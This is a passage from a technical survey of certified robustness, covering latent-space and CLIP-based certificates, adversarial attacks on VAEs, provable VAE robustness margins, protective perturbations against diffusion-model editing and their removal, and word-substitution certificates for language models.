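Zhang, Hu and colleagues also smoothed over concepts by randomly switching attributes on or off inside the generator. For birds, the average certified number of switches was below 0.01 for both classifiers, so almost no image had a certificate against even one changed attribute. For RIVAL-10, the average reached about 3 of 18 attributes.

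### Directions given by text

A generator has to learn each kind of change from data. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid using a generator by working with models such as CLIP, which turn images and sentences into vectors of length 1 in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and picks the class with the largest inner product.

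Two sentences that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in this space. Yang and colleagues split the image's vector into a part in that plane and a part perpendicular to it. They then rotate the first part towards the second sentence and leave the perpendicular part alone. At angle φ, the lead of one class over another is

lead(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

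where A, B and C depend on the image, the two sentences and the two classes. The label can change only where a lead is zero, and a formula gives those angles exactly. For example, if A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, the lead starts at 0.4 and reaches zero at about 48 degrees. Solving this for every pair of classes divides the whole rotation into intervals with a constant label, without any sampling or relaxation.

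For one photograph of gyoza, the label stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the rotation towards "triangular" and then became "samosa". Rotating towards "soft" changed the label to "dumplings" after 63%, which is hardly a mistake because gyoza are dumplings. Rotating towards "on a plate" never changed the label.

The certificate is exact for the rotated vectors, but these may not be the vectors of any real image. To test this, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which the attribute changes gradually and fitted a path to their vectors. They compared the share of each path on which the label stays the same. For generated pictures of pets that change colour, the text-based path differed from the fitted one by 6.9 percentage points on average, while ExactLine, which interpolates in a straight line between the first and last images, differed by 12.6. For real photographs of aircraft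 from different viewpoints, the differences were 26.8 and 31.9 points, so neither method followed the real change closely. The text-based path was worse than ExactLine in a few cases, such as aircraft backgrounds, where it differed by 14.9 points against 13.0. Several differences were zero, but these may come from sequences in which the label never changed, and Yang and colleagues say they provide little evidence.

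Yang and colleagues also calculate how much mismatch between images and text the certificate can tolerate. If the vectors of a matching image and sentence may differ by up to δ, a label is safe only where its lead over every other class exceeds δ times the distance between the two class vectors. The lead can never exceed that distance, so no label is safe once δ reaches 1. A matching pair with a cosine similarity of 0.5 already differs by 1, and CLIP's similarities for matching pairs are usually lower. Yang and colleagues chose the values of δ instead of measuring them, and they acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when the mismatch is large.

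### What a latent certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only images that the generator can make. GCERT cannot certify changes that were absent from its generator's training data. Wong and Kolter measure how closely a generator can reproduce a real altered image by searching the permitted latent codes for the closest match. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and fog, the remaining error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, more than twice the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. A real corrupted image may therefore lie well outside the set that the proof covers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes this kind of mismatch between a learned specification and reality as common in formal verification and often unavoidable. Its method for learned generators also handles only classifiers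 smaller than a ResNet.

The certificate also doesn't cover changes that leave the manifold. For the circle classifier with the radius rule, a perfect verifier would certify every code less than 0.25 from the starting point, although moving the image outwards by 0.05 changes its label. A classifier can therefore have a latent certificate but no robustness to ordinary pixel attacks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues state that their results do not replace pixel tests. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead uses latent structure to certify pixel changes. It fits one Gaussian per class to the outputs of a pretrained encoder and assigns each image to the best-fitting class. Because the encoder's output can move only a limited distance when the image changes slightly, the guarantee covers every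 image within a certain L2 distance of the original, on or off the manifold.

None of these proofs checks whether the classifier's label is correct. For example, if a classifier provably answers "5" along the whole line from the code of a 5 to the code of a 6, it is wrong at the end. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used no human labels. They kept only the generated images on which their two classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct, so a mistake that both classifiers make can receive a large certified radius. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends having people review both the changes that a generator has learned and the counterexamples that the verifier finds.

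## When the generative model is the target

A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, so the size of an attack on a classifier is the size of the change in the input. A generative model returns an image or a text, which can be slightly or completely wrong. Measuring an attack on such a model therefore requires two limits, one on how far the input may move and one on how far the output must move for the attack to count as a success.

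### Attacks on variational autoencoders

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a hypothetical attack on a sender and a receiver who use a shared VAE to compress pictures. The sender transmits only the latent code, and the receiver decodes it. An attacker with a copy of the VAE offers the sender a slightly altered photograph of a kitten. The receiver decodes the photograph's latent code and sees something else, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

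To find the altered image x′, Kos and colleagues minimise

λ · (L2 distance between x′ and the original) + attack loss

The attack has no fixed perturbation budget, because λ only sets how heavily it penalizes large changes. The experiments used three attack losses, mostly on a VAE-GAN, a type of hybrid that Stutz and colleagues also trained.

The classifier attack trains a small classifier on the latent codes, then searches for an input whose code gets the attacker's chosen label. On MNIST, the attack changed the classifier's label almost every time, but the decoded picture often did not show the chosen digit. When the target was 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. The added classifier sometimes gives confident labels to codes far from those of real images, and the decoder does not produce plausible pictures from such codes.

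The VAE-loss attack changes the reconstruction term of the VAE's training loss to compare the output for x′ with the output for a target image. The latent attack minimises the L2 distance between the latent codes of x′ and the target, without using the output.

For all three, success means that the decoded picture belongs to the target class. To check this automatically, Kos and colleagues re-encode the decoded picture and pass the new code to the added classifier. This check uses the encoder under attack, so the encoder's mistakes can make the result wrong. For faces, which have no natural classes, they compare the pictures by eye.

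| Attack | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 MNIST images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 |

The size of the input change means little unless the output is also measured. The classifier attack made the smallest changes on SVHN, but Kos and colleagues found no setting at which it worked there. In a test with 0 as the target digit, about 85 of 100 outputs of the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. On MNIST the two attacks did about equally well, although two of the published result tables match to two decimal places in every cell, so one is probably a copy of the other.

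The changes are also fairly large. Shamir and colleagues needed an average L2 change of about 1 to fool an MNIST classifier, a third of what the latent attack used, though Kos and colleagues did not search for the smallest change that works. Two of the 12 altered house numbers they display already look like zeros before the model reconstructs them, so a faithful reconstruction would also show a zero.

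### When a reconstruction counts as robust

Any change to a VAE's input changes its output a little, so a VAE would not be robust at any input under the ordinary definition, which requires the output to stay the same. Its encoding is also random. The encoder returns a mean μ(x) and a noise level σ(x) for each latent variable, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution, so one image can produce many reconstructions.

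Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, define r-robustness to handle both problems. A model is r-robust to a perturbation δ if its output stays within a distance r of the clean output more often than not:

probability that ‖output for x + δ − output for x‖₂ ≤ r is greater than ½

For a VAE they take the clean output to be g(μ(x)), the reconstruction without noise. The robustness margin is the largest L2 size below which every perturbation meets this condition. Let p be the probability that the encoder's noise alone keeps the output within r. Then

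margin ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest noise level, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all the partial derivatives of μ(x). The numerator is the certified radius from randomised smoothing, and dividing by ‖J‖ converts a distance between codes into a distance between images. If σ_min is 0.1, p is 0.9 and ‖J‖ is 0.5, the margin is at least 0.1 × 1.28 / 0.5 ≈ 0.26. If p is ½ or less, the noise alone spoils the reconstruction at least half the time, and the formula gives no margin.

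The result treats the encoder as linear around the image, so it is exact only for perturbations small enough to stay where the encoder is linear. It also assumes that the perturbation changes the mean code but not the noise level. Camuto and colleagues tested this second assumption with an attack that pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean one, and found that most of the damage came from the change in the mean.

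According to the formula, a VAE should be more robust if its encoder adds more noise or reacts less to its input. Giving more weight to the training penalty that keeps codes close to a Gaussian does both, and Camuto and colleagues measured larger margins on MNIST when they increased this weight. If the weight is too high, the reconstructions become so poor that the model fails the condition without any attack.

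### A margin chosen before training

Camuto and colleagues must train a VAE before calculating its margin. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, fix the margin before training by capping the Lipschitz constants of the VAE's networks. They force every layer's weight matrix to preserve the lengths of vectors, use an activation function that only sorts values, and scale each layer so that the whole network has the chosen Lipschitz constant.

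Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant a and the encoder's mean has constant b, and the noise levels σ are fixed. A perturbation δ moves the mean code by at most b‖δ‖. The average squared distance between a random code for the clean image and one for the perturbed image is then at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖², and the decoder stretches any distance by at most a. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, the output moves by more than r with probability at most a²(b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²)/r². For the output to stay within r with probability at least q, it is enough that

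‖δ‖ ≤ √((1 − q)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

This bound holds for every image, including images outside the model's training set. A second bound, from the tail of the chi-squared distribution, is better in some settings. More noise shrinks this margin because the guarantee comes from the smoothness of the networks, and the noise only adds to the spread of outputs. More noise enlarges the margin that Camuto and colleagues derived.

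Barrett and colleagues found that Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful on their digits. Smaller constants hurt the reconstructions too much, and larger ones gave no more robustness than an ordinary VAE. With r = 8 and q = ½, as in their experiments, and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 0.22 for constants of 5 and 0.05 for constants of 10. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues used changes more than ten times as large, though on a different model. The true margins that Barrett and colleagues estimated with attacks were larger than the guaranteed ones, and they acknowledge that the bounds are often loose.

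The output limit also allows large changes. Two digits that each have 80 white pixels on black, 48 of them shared, differ in 64 pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their L2 distance is exactly 8, so a VAE could turn one into the other within the guarantee.

### Protective perturbations

An artist may not want a generative model to imitate their style, and a person may not want strangers to use one to edit their photographs. A protective perturbation is a small change that the owner adds to a picture before publishing it, so that latent diffusion models handle it badly.

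PhotoGuard's encoder attack pushes the picture's latent array towards that of an uninformative image, much like the latent attack on VAEs. AdvDM raises the diffusion model's own training loss. Glaze, a tool for artists, targets style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it picks a target style neither too close to the artist's own nor too far from it, copies the work in that style, and shifts the original's features towards the copy's. A threshold set by the user limits the visible difference.

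Most other methods limit the L∞ norm of the perturbation, and budgets in recent tests run from 4/255 to 32/255. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) argue in *VETO* that comparing protections at equal budgets is unfair because the perturbations look very different. They instead plot LPIPS, as a measure of visible damage, against the share of edits that still succeed. An edit succeeds if it carries out the request, keeps the identity of the person or object, and has no artefacts that make it unusable.

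The paper's own method, VETO, targets attention, the mechanism by which an editor uses details of the source picture as it generates the new one. VETO spreads the attention between the two pictures as widely as possible, so that the editor cannot pick out particular details. The picture's owner needs a copy of the editor but does not have to guess the instruction. The table gives human-judged results for 150 requests to put a person or object into a new scene. Each method uses the budget that minimises an equally weighted combination of LPIPS and the remaining success rate.

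| Protection | FLUX.2: budget | LPIPS | Edits that succeed | FIBO-EDIT: budget | LPIPS | Edits that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 88.67% | 0 | 0 | 58.67% |
| PhotoGuard | 12/255 | 0.22 | 7.33% | 32/255 | 0.37 | 41.33% |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 0.16 | 6.00% | 32/255 | 0.51 | 29.33% |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 0.21 | 50.67% | 16/255 | 0.23 | 34.67% |
| VETO | 4/255 | 0.05 | 7.33% | 12/255 | 0.24 | 16.67% |

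On FLUX.2, EditShield at 8/255 and DeContext at 32/255 do similar visible damage, although DeContext's budget is four times as large. Weighting safety and looks equally is arbitrary, and an owner who cares more about safety would choose larger budgets. The kind of edit also matters. With DeContext at 8/255 on FIBO-EDIT, a Gemini model judged that 10% of edits within the original scene succeeded, compared with 32% of edits that moved the subject to a new scene.

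### How long the protection lasts

After the owner publishes a picture, other people can crop it, compress it or clean it with tools that did not exist when it was published. VETO's protection holds up well when the editing model changes. Perturbations made for a compressed version of FLUX.2 kept edit success at 6% or less on the full-precision model, two fine-tuned variants and a smaller model of the same family. Changes to the picture are a bigger problem. At a perturbation size of 4/255, cropping or JPEG compression can substantially weaken the protection.

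Optimising the perturbation over randomly transformed copies of a picture helps it withstand later processing. With this change and a budget of 8/255, edits succeeded at 3% of the unprotected rate when the protected picture was not processed further, and at 55% of that rate after JPEG compression and resizing, which imitate what a social network does to an upload. Purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean the picture and can strip out the perturbation, was even harder to withstand.

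*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) concludes that routine processing is generally not enough to defeat existing protections. But the test behind this conclusion only compared the processed picture with the original for similarity and did not try to edit the processed picture. It cannot show whether an editor would still fail on a compressed picture, which Grebe and colleagues did test.

Tang and Bharati's tests of repeated editing are more informative. They protected pictures at 12/255 with four methods. After one edit, unprotected pictures had an average similarity to the original of 0.73, and protected ones had between 0.27 and 0.47. Low similarity is the aim, since it means that the editor failed to carry the original over. Tang and Bharati also divide the similarity after each edit by its starting value and treat a falling ratio as lost protection, which is hard to justify for these methods.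 Unprotected pictures also drift, to a similarity of about 0.49 after four edits of the same kind. It is more useful to compare protected and unprotected pictures that went through the same edits. The protected ones remained less similar to the originals, so the protection still had some effect.

A person who wants to imitate a style usually fine-tunes the model on a few pictures, and can purify protected ones first. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that this purification leaves existing protections largely ineffective, and proposes a perturbation designed to resist it. Glaze's patterns recur from picture to picture, so a purification model can learn to remove them.

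In *A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models*, Zhu and Huang (2026) adapt the model and leave the pictures unchanged. They call the protection an attack and their countermeasure a defence. They first train a small add-on to Stable Diffusion on clean and perturbed images, then fine-tune on the protected pictures. Part of the add-on estimates whether an input is perturbed. For CelebA-HQ faces protected at 8/255, the method lowered the FID of the generated images from 154 to 101. The FID values are rough because each dataset had only 100 test pictures, but the improvement also appeared on a second set of faces and on landscapes.

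*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), however, reports a protection that withstands added noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and super-resolution. A protection that survives these standard operations may still fail against a fine-tuning method built to defeat it. The paper measures its output with CLIP-IQA, a learned quality score, and treats higher values as stronger protection, whereas Zhu and Huang treat higher values as better images. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable.

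### Counting changes in text

A change to text can't be made fainter the way a change to an image can, because a word either changes or stays the same. One can count the characters or words that differ, but "the film was not good" and "the film was now good" differ by one character in one word and mean opposite things. Many attacks therefore allow only synonyms, which keeps the meaning close but depends on the list of synonyms used. Another option is to turn both sentences into vectors with a neural network and limit the distance between them. Like feature distances for images, this embedding distance may miss a change that matters to a reader.

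*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies language models against changes to up to d words. It counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so the guarantee doesn't cover inserted words. The method adapts randomised smoothing. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then keeps s of the n remaining words at random, replaces the others with synonyms, and repeats this 1,000 times. It discards versions whose embeddings fall outside the main cluster and takes the most common answer to the rest.

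An attacker who changes d words affects a version directly only if it keeps at least one of them. The probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The certificate holds if the most common answer leads every other answer by more than 2γΔ, where γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the replacement step is. With 20 words, of which two stay, one changed word gives Δ = 0.1 and four give 0.37. If γ is 1, an answer with 90% of the votes against 10% is then safe for up to four changed words. If ten words stay, a single change gives Δ = 0.5 and no lead is large enough. The method must therefore replace most of the text to certify anything, unless γ is small.

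Wang and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 inputs per dataset. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An earlier method that leaves the replaced words blank reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

The proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that two texts become identical once the method has replaced every word that differs between them. That is true if the replacements depend only on the kept words, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the replacement may change from "fine" to "poor". In addition, the certificate covers only the shortened input, while an attacker edits the full text and may change which words the language model keeps.

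Counting changed words also ignores their meaning. In a mathematics problem, replacing "three apples" with "five apples" changes one word and usually the correct answer. When the correct answer changes, a model that solves both versions must change its answer too, so its certified radius should be zero. If the radius is one or more, either the certificate is wrong or the model would give the original answer to the changed problem, like the digit classifier whose label stayed the same after people redrew the digit.
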